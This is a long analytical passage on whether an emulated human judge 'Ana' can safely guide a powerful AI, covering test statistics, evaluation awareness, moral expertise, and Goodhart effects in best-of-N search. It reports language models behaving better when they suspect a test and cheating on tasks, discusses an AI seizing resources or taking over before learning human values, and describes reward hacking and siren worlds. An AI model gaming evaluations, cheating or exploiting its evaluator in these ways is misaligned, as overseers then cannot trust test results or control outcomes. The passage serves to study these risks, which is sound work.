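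Much of the dispute between Humphreys and Durán then depends on how Ana's answers are used. Suppose a town council asks her about library opening hours, debates her answer and can change its mind next month. One bad answer in a thousand would do little harm, and Durán's remedies would work well. But if a powerful AI acts on a million of her answers and any serious error could be a catastrophe, even an error rate of one in a million is too high, because it gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. Humphreys's objection is stronger for this use, because the overseer can't wait for an error and then reconsider.

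Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability depends on who uses the output. If a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take the label as certain, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same label can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Their example comes from a German project to build robots for emergencies such as suspected dirty bombs. The robot's radiation map works for solid objects, and a police officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

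An AI that acts directly on Ana's rankings skips this human step, so nobody considers, for each answer, whether she misunderstood the question. The overseer decides once, in advance, that her answers are good enough, and the AI then acts on them without questioning them unless someone has built in a condition for stopping.

Schmidt and Blatt recommend independent certifiers to help with such decisions. The certifiers would receive a list of the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt add that people have good reason to trust such institutions only where the public is free to criticise them. A certifier could tell the overseer whether Ana's engineers had tested her honestly, but would be just as short of the judge's time.

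### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that Ana makes a serious error on a proportion *p* of questions. The chance that *n* independent test questions reveal no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this falls to 5 per cent when *p* × *n* is about 3. So after *n* tests without an error, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that

p < 3/n.

This gives the earlier limit of one serious error in a thousand decisions after 3,000 clean answers. At that rate, Ana would make about 1,000 serious errors in a million decisions. She may make far fewer, or none, but the tests can't show that.

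To show that the judge makes fewer than one error in a million, the overseer needs 3 million clean comparisons, and the judge has to answer each question too. At five minutes each, her answers would take 250,000 hours, or 125 working years of 2,000 hours. Showing that she makes fewer than one error in 100 million would take 12,500 working years. If she did nothing else for one working year, she could answer 24,000 questions, enough to show an error rate below about one in 8,000.

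The requirement grows if the tests find an error, because one error in *n* questions raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have a new version of Ana, and her earlier answers count only if the repair left the rest of her judgment unchanged. This would be hard to show in a brain whose regions have adjusted to one another.

The same arithmetic applies to the method of making emulations. If engineers emulated 200 volunteers and every copy proved faithful, the method could still fail for up to 3 people in 200, or 1.5 per cent, and the judge might be one of those people.

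The overseer could save some of the judge's time. Many serious errors would be obvious to anyone, so clerks could read Ana's answers and send only the strange ones to the judge. At ten seconds an answer, fifty clerks could read 3 million in about a month. They would notice if Ana ranked a famine above a drought, but they would probably miss a sensible-sounding ranking that the judge would reject.

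The overseer could also test only the questions on which a serious error is possible. Suppose these are one in a thousand. If Ana answers 3,000 of them without an error, the limit on her rate of serious errors is one in a thousand for these questions and one in a million overall. The judge would need only 250 hours, or about six weeks. But someone has to know that a serious error is impossible on the other 999 questions in every thousand, and confirming this by testing would take almost as long as the original plan.

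The calculation also leaves out what else the overseer knows about Ana, including the results of tests on her simulator and on separate brain regions. Suppose the overseer starts out thinking it equally likely that she makes no serious errors and that she makes one in every thousand answers. After 3,000 answers without a serious error, the overseer should be about 95 per cent confident that she makes none. If the alternative is instead one error in a million, the same answers should leave the overseer only about 50.1 per cent confident. Nearly all the evidence against errors that rare would have to come from how the simulation was built and tested.

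### Why copies are not independent witnesses

Engineers could run a thousand copies of Ana at once, but this wouldn't shorten the tests. If the copies all answer the same 3,000 questions, the overseer still has only 3,000 comparisons with the judge. If each copy answers a different 3,000, the judge must answer 3 million.

The overseer might instead ask several copies the same question and trust them if they agree, but this would not catch a fault that all the copies share. Suppose a fault in Ana's program makes every copy wrong on the same questions, one in every thousand. The chance that two copies are both wrong about a question is then one in a thousand, whereas it would be one in a million if their errors were independent.

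Copies do help with random errors. Suppose that random disturbances also make each copy err independently on 10 per cent of close questions. A majority of 21 copies would err this way on only about 1.4 close questions in a million. The vote would look very steady, but the fault they share would be as common as before.

Letting copies of Ana live apart for a few years would give them different experiences, but they would still come from the same scan and run on the same simulator. Human appeal judges can correct a colleague partly because their brains, training and prejudices differ from hers. If every hospital and ministry consulted a copy of Ana, one fault could affect all of them at once, and another copy would probably confirm the mistake on appeal.

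### Questions that Ana recognises as tests

The 3/n limit also assumes that Ana answers test questions as she would answer real ones. Current language models give some reason to doubt this. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

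Suppose Ana suspected a test equally often and always behaved her best when she did. Then only 120 of 3,000 clean answers would be evidence of how she behaves when she suspects nothing. The upper limit on her error rate in real use would be 3/120, or one in 40, instead of one in a thousand. To lower that limit to one in a million, the overseer would need 75 million comparisons, which would take the judge 3,125 years.

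This is close to the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may still behave normally. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

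Another experiment found that mentioning a test could reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without that statement and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

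Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 per cent of the company's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

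These findings are about language models, and an emulated human might react differently. But Ana may expect the engineers to alter or delete her if her answers seem odd, which would give her a motive that the judge lacks. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the overseer should hide the purpose of a question as well as the fact that it is a test. To find out how Ana weighs the interests of future people, for example, the overseer could place a few questions about them among hundreds on other subjects.

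It would be better to choose the tests from real decisions. After Ana has answered a question, but before the AI acts, the question could be selected at random for the judge to answer too. Ana couldn't save her best behaviour for the tests, because nobody would know which questions were tests until she had answered them. The tests would also be a random sample of the questions the AI really asks, so if the judge checked 3,000 out of a million decisions and found no serious error, the one-in-a-thousand limit would apply to Ana's actual work.

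The judge would have to remain alive and available, and the AI would have to wait for her. The lottery also leaves 997,000 decisions unchecked, which could still include about a thousand serious errors. For irreversible decisions, the overseer would have to send every question to the judge, and the AI would then have little use for Ana.

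## What a value judgment could be checked against

Claim 5 is that the judge's opinion deserves the authority the AI gives it. Someone who doubts a weather forecast can check it by waiting for the weather, but counting deaths cannot settle whether Ana was right to rank the treatment above the water pipes.

A critic who calls the ranking mistaken might mean that it differs from the judge's *present view*, which is how she would rank the policies if asked today. The critic might instead mean that it differs from her *considered view*, which is how she would rank them after studying the facts and thinking for as long as she liked. Or the critic might mean that the pipes are the *right answer*, whatever the judge would say. These standards can conflict. The judge might favour the patients today and switch to the pipes after a year of thought, even though the patients were the right answer.

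The overseer can test Ana against the judge's present view by asking the judge, which is enough to check claims 2 to 4. The overseer can only partly test Ana against the judge's considered view. The overseer can give both of them the same papers and a month to think, and if only the judge changes her mind, that counts against Ana. But nobody can observe what the judge would conclude after a century of thought.

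Views of ethics differ on whether any observation could show that Ana had missed the right answer. Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so for them a perfect match with the judge is evidence that Ana is right only if the judge is reliable. Some relativists hold that what is right for a person depends on that person's own values. For them, Ana's match with the judge's considered view might settle what is right for the judge, but not for anyone else. Constructivists hold that the right answer is whatever a certain reasoning procedure would produce, so they could check whether Ana had followed it.

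The best standard may also depend on what the AI controls. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, see nothing wrong with a personal assistant following its user's preferences if it can affect only that user. They argue that a system able to shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on any one person's preferences. The judge's present view might therefore be enough to decide her own medical treatment, but not a government's budget.

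Dale and Saad also discuss a reason to doubt everyone's values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that natural selection acted like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Dale and Saad say it is extremely controversial whether such arguments succeed. If such an argument is sound, a perfect emulation would inherit the judge's unjustified values, and comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

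### Moral experts and weather forecasters

The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks that moral experts can exist but are hard to identify. In *Are there moral experts?*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, she compares them with weather apps. Anyone can check an app without consulting another one, by going outside to see whether it is raining. Similarly, people who can't make shoes can still tell which cobbler's shoes last. But when the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard reach different moral conclusions, an observer has no such independent check and has to compare their conclusions with her own moral judgment.

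Pierson and Gibert add that this makes experts hardest to find for the people who most need them. People with bad moral judgment tend to choose advisers who share its faults, whereas a terrible sense of direction doesn't stop anyone from recognising a good guide. An overseer who cares little about future people will think the judge wise for putting the patients first. Three thousand matching answers would not help, because they would show only that Ana agrees with the judge, not that either is right.

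Qualifications do not identify a moral expert. Singer has proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that attentive undergraduates meet these conditions after one course, and that professors who meet them far better still disagree about all kinds of moral questions.

McGrath thinks ethics and forecasting differ in degree. Unrest, for example, may be evidence that a society is unjust. Phillips (2020) discusses another case in a review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*. If you believe that a practice is seriously wrong and that a colleague is a decent person, then discover that the colleague does it regularly, you might reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. Phillips accepts this, but points out that the discovery is evidence about the practice only because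 you already believe your colleague is decent, which is itself a moral belief.

McGrath also describes a kind of moral track record. Suppose the overseer and the judge have disagreed about 20 cases, and the overseer later came to agree with her in 14, while she came to agree with the overseer in 2. The overseer then has some reason to think she is more likely to be right about their next disagreement. However, the overseer may have changed position because the judge argues well. It would be better evidence if the changes had followed from experience, such as a week on a hospital ward, rather than from her arguments.

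The same method can use history. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals, and John Stuart Mill about women. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath agrees that such a record counts in favour of their theory, although one would have to compare the records of other schools. But this assumes that present-day opinion is correct.

### Taking a moral view on trust

Even an overseer who had found a moral expert might hesitate to adopt the expert's views without understanding them. McGrath imagines a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat himself but believes it is wrong because his wife says so. This seems odd, though it wouldn't if he took her word about which way to drive. McGrath calls this *pure* moral deference, because the man relies on his wife's moral judgment and not on facts that she knows and he doesn't. By contrast, a student who accepts a historian's opinion about which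 Nazi was the worst is mostly relying on the historian's knowledge of what each one did.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, uses the idea of moral understanding to explain why it seems odd to adopt a moral view on someone else's word. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice. Hills gives the example of a shopkeeper who returns the right change only because somebody told him that he should, and so does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right.

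Hills concludes that such trust is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. She cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who opposes sexism but often can't recognise it. Jones thinks he should have taken the word of women who could. The blog essay *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if relying on testimony is less than ideal, people wouldn't necessarily do better to ignore a reliable adviser.

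The philosopher David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer. Suppose that the overseer would choose the worse policy 30 per cent of the time and the judge only 10 per cent. An overseer who ignored the judge for the sake of moral understanding would triple other people's risk of getting the worse policy.

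Enoch connects the unease about moral deference with a wider unease about relying on opaque evidence in moral matters, meaning evidence that something is right that doesn't show why. Ana's ranking, given without reasons, is evidence of this kind. Reading her neurons might not change that, but asking for her reasons could. If the overseer follows her argument and finds that it holds up in similar cases, the overseer is closer to taking advice, which Hills accepts, than to pure deference. But nobody could check a million rankings this way.

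*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation of the oddity: people who defer are usually deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are. If so, the overseer needs a reason to think that the judge is better placed, and faces McGrath's difficulty again.

None of these arguments makes deferring to a faithful emulation much worse than deferring to the judge herself. In a choice between two policies, Ana can be wrong only if the judge is wrong or Ana differs from her. If the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and Ana differs from her 2 per cent, Ana is wrong at most 12 per cent of the time, still well below the overseer's 30. But nobody knows how to measure the judge's error rate, so the 10 per cent is the weak point. The calculation also assumes that Ana works under the judge's usual conditions and that the judge has one settled answer to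 each question.

### When the order of the questions changes the answer

Even professional philosophers often lack settled answers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups moral dilemmas in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch version, that person can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Other dilemmas concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and whether luck affects how much blame a person deserves.

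The order of the cases affected all three groups by similar amounts. As Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) later summarised the results, people were more likely to judge the two trolley cases morally equivalent if they saw the footbridge case first. Opinions about the switch case changed more than opinions about the footbridge case. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

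The follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), added a well-known puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Officials can save 200 for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In the original 1981 experiment, 72 per cent of people chose the certain option. Other people chose between the same outcomes described as deaths, with either 400 dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option.

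Philosophers were no less susceptible to order and wording than other academics. Making them pause and consider different versions of the case didn't help. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the puzzles, said they already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on the issue. Experts did slightly better in a later study of five biases, which its researchers describe in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Some of the biases affected ethicists too, but in some cases less than they affected laypeople.

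People find these dilemmas hard, and the results don't suggest that anyone's opinion of torture depends on what they read just before. But the choice between the treatment and the pipes is also hard. The judge might favour the treatment 70 per cent of the time if the question mentioned the patients first, and 50 per cent if it mentioned the pipes first. An emulation faithful to her present view would have to reproduce this difference. If the engineers removed it, Ana would be a worse copy of the judge as she is now, but perhaps a better guide to her considered view.

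The effect of order would be easier to measure in Ana than in the judge, because the judge would remember the question. If the overseer asked Ana 100 times in each order, always from the same saved state, a difference of 20 percentage points would be about three times the random error. The overseer would need many pairs of similar questions to estimate how sensitive the judge is to order.

### A century at the terminal

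Long reflection might remove the effects of order and wording, which is one reason to care about the judge's considered view. But it might also change her for the worse. Readers on LessWrong raised several objections of this kind when Christiano published his construction in 2012, in which a simulated person deliberates for as long as it takes.

One reader compared simulating a person to get their value judgments to kidnapping someone and locking them in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years, the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite, and so might a simulated copy. Entertainment might distract the prisoner or change the values the question was supposed to reveal. If the simulation would end once it produced an answer, the simulated person might think mainly about dying.

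Christiano replied that the person could create pleasant surroundings and company. The reader answered that complete control over one's surroundings is dangerous too. The person could start by creating an attractive companion and end up putting off the question forever. Small early choices about the surroundings could also shape all the later ones. Another reader thought that creating a productive community and keeping everyone's values steady, including one's own, was far too hard for one person.

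Christiano also pointed out that someone who found an infinitely powerful computer on their desk would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation. He expected this to change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. Ana might similarly come to care more about emulations than the judge does, and the overseer couldn't easily tell whether she had learned something or was biased in her own favour.

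Defenders of such designs answer that the people inside can foresee these dangers as well as anyone outside can. For instance, they could keep part of their community separate and let the others study it for signs of trouble. But they might notice a danger only after it had changed them, so it would be wise for the designers to tell them about the known dangers at the start.

Shorter consultations avoid much of the risk. Suppose that each year of isolation carries a 1 per cent chance of a lasting change in values that the judge would reject. About 63 per cent of emulations would undergo such a change within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but only about one in 5,000 would within a week. The overseer could also run a hundred copies in parallel for a century and compare their judgments. Random changes would show up as disagreement, but the overseer would miss a change that isolation caused in every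 copy.

Even if the judge stayed healthy for a century, she might not arrive at good values. Philosophers often adjust their general principles and their opinions about particular cases until the two fit together, which they call *reflective equilibrium*. According to Phillips, McGrath objects that someone who starts out convinced that morality requires occasional random killing could reach this equilibrium and still hold unjustified beliefs. Phillips replies that justification may belong to a process of reasoning that many people share, and that if they start from mistaken convictions, they are unlucky but not unjustified. On that view, the judge needs colleagues who start from different convictions, rather than copies of herself.

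### Philosophy without experiments

Dai (2019) doubts that a thoughtful person could answer the AI's questions in a week. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argues that a good long-term future depends on right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He thinks it fairly likely that answering them will take at least a hundred years.

In 2013 Dai compared three approaches, one of which was to use simulated people like Ana. He adds two that others have suggested since. People could halt technological progress and reflect for thousands or millions of years, or they could build AIs that accept correction and protect their users until somebody finds the answers. Dai thinks competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard for any of the five to succeed without something going wrong.

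In the discussion below the essay, Dai told the AI researcher Rohin Shah that technology is less likely than philosophy to go "off the rails", because engineers can run experiments. People couldn't use experiments to check whether an AI that appeared to be helping them with philosophy really was. Another participant suggested that a fairly good future, rather than the best possible one, might not require such difficult answers. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on it. Despite his doubts about the black box, he also named a design involving idealised humans as one of the two most promising technical ways to undo damage to people's values.

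Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful. It argues that philosophy could advance quickly because it needs no contact with the physical world, and that an AI could presumably copy whatever allows humans to know philosophical truths. An emulation is the most literal way to do that. If the copy is accurate, Ana has the judge's philosophical ability, whatever it consists of, but that doesn't show the overseer how good the ability is.

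The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks there may be less to get right. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people who agree about how to treat pets may still wonder whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend their concepts to this case, but they may still want an AI to do it their way. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of such "human-like philosophy", but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

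A faithful emulation would have both the capability and the disposition, at least as far as the judge does. Carlsmith mentions that trustworthy AIs might later help develop whole brain emulation for the most sensitive questions. If he is right that some moral questions have no answer beyond how humans would extend their concepts, the considered view of some human is the only standard for those questions, and matching the judge matters more than it would to a realist. But different people may extend the same concept differently, so someone would still have to decide why the judge's way should prevail.

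Carlsmith also denies that people must settle all this before they build powerful AI. People constantly make philosophical mistakes and can often correct them later, and an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that it shouldn't kill everyone. His main exception is manipulation. If an AI can predict how a person's answer will change with the way it presents a question, it can't find out what counts as manipulation just by asking. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results make this a practical worry for anyone who consults Ana, because whoever chooses the order of the questions can influence her answers.

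Carlsmith largely agrees with Dai about feedback. People can eventually check whether a forecast about technology was right, but Carlsmith says ethicists never get this kind of empirical feedback. They can observe that opinions have converged, but not whether the shared opinion is right.

### Checks that need no known answer

The overseer can still look for signs of error without knowing the right answers, for example by putting the same question to Ana in different words or in a different order. Suppose she reverses her ranking in 30 per cent of such pairs. If one policy really is better in each case, one answer in each reversed pair must be wrong, so at least 15 per cent of all these answers are wrong. But even consistent answers could all be wrong. Someone who always favours the older claimant may be perfectly consistent, and so may McGrath's believer in random killing.

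The overseer can also show the judge the conclusions Ana reached on reflection and her reasons, and ask whether the judge endorses them. This makes the judge's considered view partly testable. If Ana has spent a simulated year on the pipes and the judge can follow her argument in an afternoon, the judge's agreement is some evidence that the year improved Ana's judgment rather than corrupted it. The judge's refusal is harder to interpret, because some conclusions may make sense only to someone who has spent the year.

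Her agreement may also show only that Ana is persuasive. To test this, the overseer could have another copy of Ana write the best possible case for the opposite conclusion, and show the judge either that case or Ana's own, chosen at random. Suppose the overseer starts out 50 per cent confident that Ana's conclusions are ones the judge would reach by herself, and the judge endorses 90 per cent of them. If she also endorses 80 per cent of the conclusions a copy was assigned to argue for, her endorsement should raise the overseer's confidence only to about 53 per cent (0.9/1.7). If she endorses 20 per cent of those, it should raise it to about 82 per cent (0.9/1.1).

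Finally, the overseer can have 100 copies of Ana reflect separately, varying their surroundings, their colleagues and the order of the arguments. If 95 of them reach the same conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on those conditions, though it may depend on something all the copies share, such as a fault in the scan or a prejudice Ana has had since childhood. If they split 60 to 40, Ana may have no single considered view on the question, and the AI shouldn't act as if she had one.

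Emulations of people from different moral traditions would provide a stronger test. If they first disagreed about how much future people matter and then converged, a realist could take this as some evidence that they had found the right answer. It would be weaker evidence to someone persuaded by the evolutionary arguments that Dale and Saad describe. Natural selection shaped all these people, and if it left them all caring too little about people they will never meet, they could agree and still be wrong about the pipes.

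## When the AI predicts the emulation or searches for what it would approve

Claim 6 is that the AI doesn't use Ana in a way that concentrates her errors. The tests so far mostly assume that someone asks Ana an ordinary question, runs the program and reads the answer. A powerful AI might instead guess what she would say without running her, or search a huge number of options for the one she would rate highest. Either could make even a well-tested emulation unsafe to rely on.

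### Estimating an answer that nobody computes

If Ana takes ten minutes to rate an option, a million options would take her 19 years of simulated time. An AI could save most of that time by learning to predict her ratings. In the construction Christiano proposed in 2012, the AI would have to predict them, because nobody could ever run the simulation. The overseer then relies on the AI's estimates of Ana's ratings, and comparing Ana with the judge doesn't show how accurate those estimates are.

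For short questions, engineers can hide some of Ana's answers from the AI and check whether it predicts them. If Ana differs from the judge on 2 per cent of choices between two options, and the AI's predictions differ from Ana's choices on 3 per cent, the predictions differ from the judge's choices on at most 5 per cent. Nobody can run this check on conclusions that Ana would reach only after a century of thought.

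Christiano expected the AI to predict the simulated person's judgments even though it can't run the simulation. People can't run it either, but they are confident that the person inside it would object to torture. An AI that reasons as well as people do should therefore reach the same conclusion.

Dai objected with a variation on the definition in which the programmers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from it. The definition now begins by searching every possible file for the one that matches the hash, then continues as before. It still picks out the same person and the same answer, and people still know that this person would object to torture. But the AI can't carry out the search, so it can't learn even that from the definition.

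Christiano had already allowed for an AI that couldn't do this reasoning itself. Such an AI could notice that people are good at predicting each other, then borrow their methods or ask them. Dai doubted that an AI with limited computing power could develop a usable model of a human. He also wondered what it could ask people, since nobody knows how to define torture formally.

Language models have since weakened the second doubt, because they can discuss torture in ordinary words and predict average moral opinion well. But the AI would still have to work out that its definition refers to a human like the ones it is questioning. It would also learn only what people *think* Ana would say. Their guesses are good enough on torture, but they may have no idea how she would rank the treatment and the pipes.

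Christiano later acknowledged the concern that an AI able to acquire power might be unable to reason about such an abstract goal. Kosoy was more pessimistic, arguing that people can judge whether a mathematical statement is likely to be true only if it has a short proof or refutation, so an AI might have no good way to estimate the result of a long process of reflection. Christiano thought a person could still pursue such a goal as well as they were able, and would need to be very good only at short-term tasks such as gathering resources.

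### What the AI does in the meantime

An AI that is good at gathering resources but doesn't yet know what Ana values could do great harm. Nesov feared that it would first acquire whatever is useful for almost any goal, at people's expense, because it would not yet have learned that people matter. Another participant warned that it might use up the whole universe computing the answer.

Dai was less worried about this. He thought that an AI able to see the advantage of taking over the world would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything, and that with realistic computing power it might not manage to do anything at all. But his example suggests that an AI could see the advantage of taking over without seeing that it should avoid destruction, because it can learn how to build computers from physics and engineering, which the hash doesn't conceal.

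Even a rough estimate of Ana's values would prevent some harm. Suppose that clearing a forest to build computers would gain the AI 1 point, and that the AI estimates a 20 per cent chance that Ana would count the loss of the forest as 100 points. The expected loss is 20 points, so the AI should leave the forest alone. But an AI with no idea what Ana values would have no reason to spare the forest. The overseer therefore needs an interim rule that doesn't depend on her, such as a ban on irreversible actions without human permission. Engineers have to test separately whether the AI will follow this rule, because tests of Ana provide no evidence that it will.

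The people inside Christiano's simulation may also predict the AI, by simulating it to decide what number to return. Dai pointed out that the AI could anticipate this and choose its behaviour to make them return a goal that is easy to achieve. Nesov replied that the program should take no input from the AI, and that the people inside shouldn't simulate the AI until they know how to do it safely. The overseer could similarly avoid telling Ana how the AI will respond to her answers, but then she couldn't judge its plans in detail.

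### Futures that only look good

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the theorem about preferences with Mindermann, used Christiano's construction to show the danger of searching. He described *siren worlds*, possible futures that look excellent to whoever inspects them but are terrible. He first imagined a malicious AI designing one. It would have plenty of room to hide harm, because an inspector can check only a small part of a whole future. Armstrong argued that even without a malicious designer, a search for the highest-rated of all possible futures may find a siren world, if such worlds are possible.

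A future can also get a misleadingly high rating without hiding anything terrible. In what Armstrong called a *marketing world*, everything serves to impress the inspector. People who are really happy don't spend all day proving it, so a world of convincing actors could get a higher rating than theirs. Because the search selects the future with the highest rating, a world designed only to impress has an advantage, even though good futures may well outnumber fakes, since deception takes extra effort.

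A perfect copy of the judge wouldn't solve this problem, because if the judge would approve of a siren world, so would Ana. The search can exploit the judge's own weaknesses as well as any mistakes in copying her.

### The best of a million options

A search doesn't always go wrong. Suppose the real values of the options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread, or standard deviation, of 1. Ana's rating of each option is its real value plus an error, which follows a bell curve with a spread of 0.5 and doesn't depend on the real value. Her ratings then have a spread of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12.

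Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a standard approximation for the highest of *n* such ratings. If their spread is σ, the highest is near

σ × [√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n))].

For a million options this is about 4.8σ (the exact average is 4.86σ), so Ana's top rating will be about 5.4. Real value accounts for 1² / (1² + 0.5²), or 80 per cent, of the variance in her ratings, so on average 80 per cent of a high rating is real. The option she rates highest is therefore worth about 4.4. Someone with perfect judgment would have found one worth about 4.9, so Ana's errors reduce the value of her choice only slightly.

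Her rating still overstates the winner by about 1 point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. An overseer who knew both spreads could correct for it by multiplying the top rating by 0.8.

In this example, searching more always helps. The best-rated of 1,000 options is worth about 2.9 on average, and the best-rated of a million is worth 4.4. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. Among the very highest-rated options, Ana's ratings are almost no help in telling which is better, but the average real value of those options keeps rising as the search continues.

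### When the winner is almost all error

Large errors are extremely rare on a bell curve. With a spread of 0.5, Ana would overrate only about one option in 3.5 million by more than 2.5 points. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, large errors are still rare but much more common than on a bell curve.

Suppose that Ana's errors have the same spread of 0.5 but follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve on which an error twice as large is only about eight times as rare. The largest overrating among a million options will then typically be about 34 points. The best-rated option will have a rating of about 34 but an average real value of about 0.1, so the AI will do little better than if it had chosen at random.

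*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of real value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the real values, then as the required rating rises, the average value of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options. If the errors have a light enough tail and real value has no upper limit, the average value of the options that reach the required rating rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the errors. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further searching is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

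Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on what Ana is judging. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the judge rates very good and very bad options perfectly but makes errors with a spread of 2 on ordinary ones, whose values lie between −1 and 1. After a long enough search, the winner will almost certainly be an overrated ordinary option, worth at most 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a worse example, in which the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable options. As the required rating rises, the average real value of the options that meet it falls towards the lowest possible.

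The overseer might notice a heavy tail by recording the size of Ana's errors as well as their number. In 3,000 comparisons, the largest overrating would typically be about 5 points on the heavy-tailed curve and less than 2 on the bell curve. But this check would probably fail if her errors followed the bell curve except that she overrated one option in 100,000 by 20 points. A test of 3,000 options would have only a 3 per cent chance of including one of these, while an AI searching through a million would almost certainly find one and choose it.

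A clean record on ordinary questions gives the overseer very little evidence about the option that a large search selects. A proof that the simulator follows its rules for every input still holds, though it doesn't show that Ana judges well. Tests are still useful if the examiner searched for bad answers about as hard as the AI will search. Random checks of the options the AI has chosen are also useful, because they come after the search.

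### What happens when AI systems pursue a learned score

Developers use *reward models*, programs that have learned to predict how people would rate an answer, to train language models or choose among their answers. These language models are the closest existing thing to an AI that seeks Ana's approval. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found little sign of heavy tails, although one test was ambiguous. If the errors were also independent of real quality, searching harder for highly rated answers should keep improving the answers. It often doesn't, and they suspect that the errors aren't independent.

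Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. On school mathematics problems, the chosen answers were right 79.3 per cent of the time at best, but 71.5 per cent when the reward model chose from all 512. On harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. Every problem had a known answer, so the choices had indisputably become worse.

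This can happen if the ratings of bad answers vary more than those of good ones. Suppose half the answers are good, with an average rating of 2 and a spread of 1, and half are bad, with an average of 0 and a spread of 1.5. The highest-rated answer in a small search is usually good, but in a large enough search it is usually bad. Yano and colleagues' rough formula puts the crossover at exp(2² / (2 × 0.5²)), or about 3,000 answers. A more exact calculation puts it in the tens of thousands.

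Training a model to get high scores can have the same effect. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical questions, using an inexpensive AI judge that scored their answers against a list of criteria. A stronger judge's score rose to 31.2 per cent and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. The stronger judge may also be wrong, but Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

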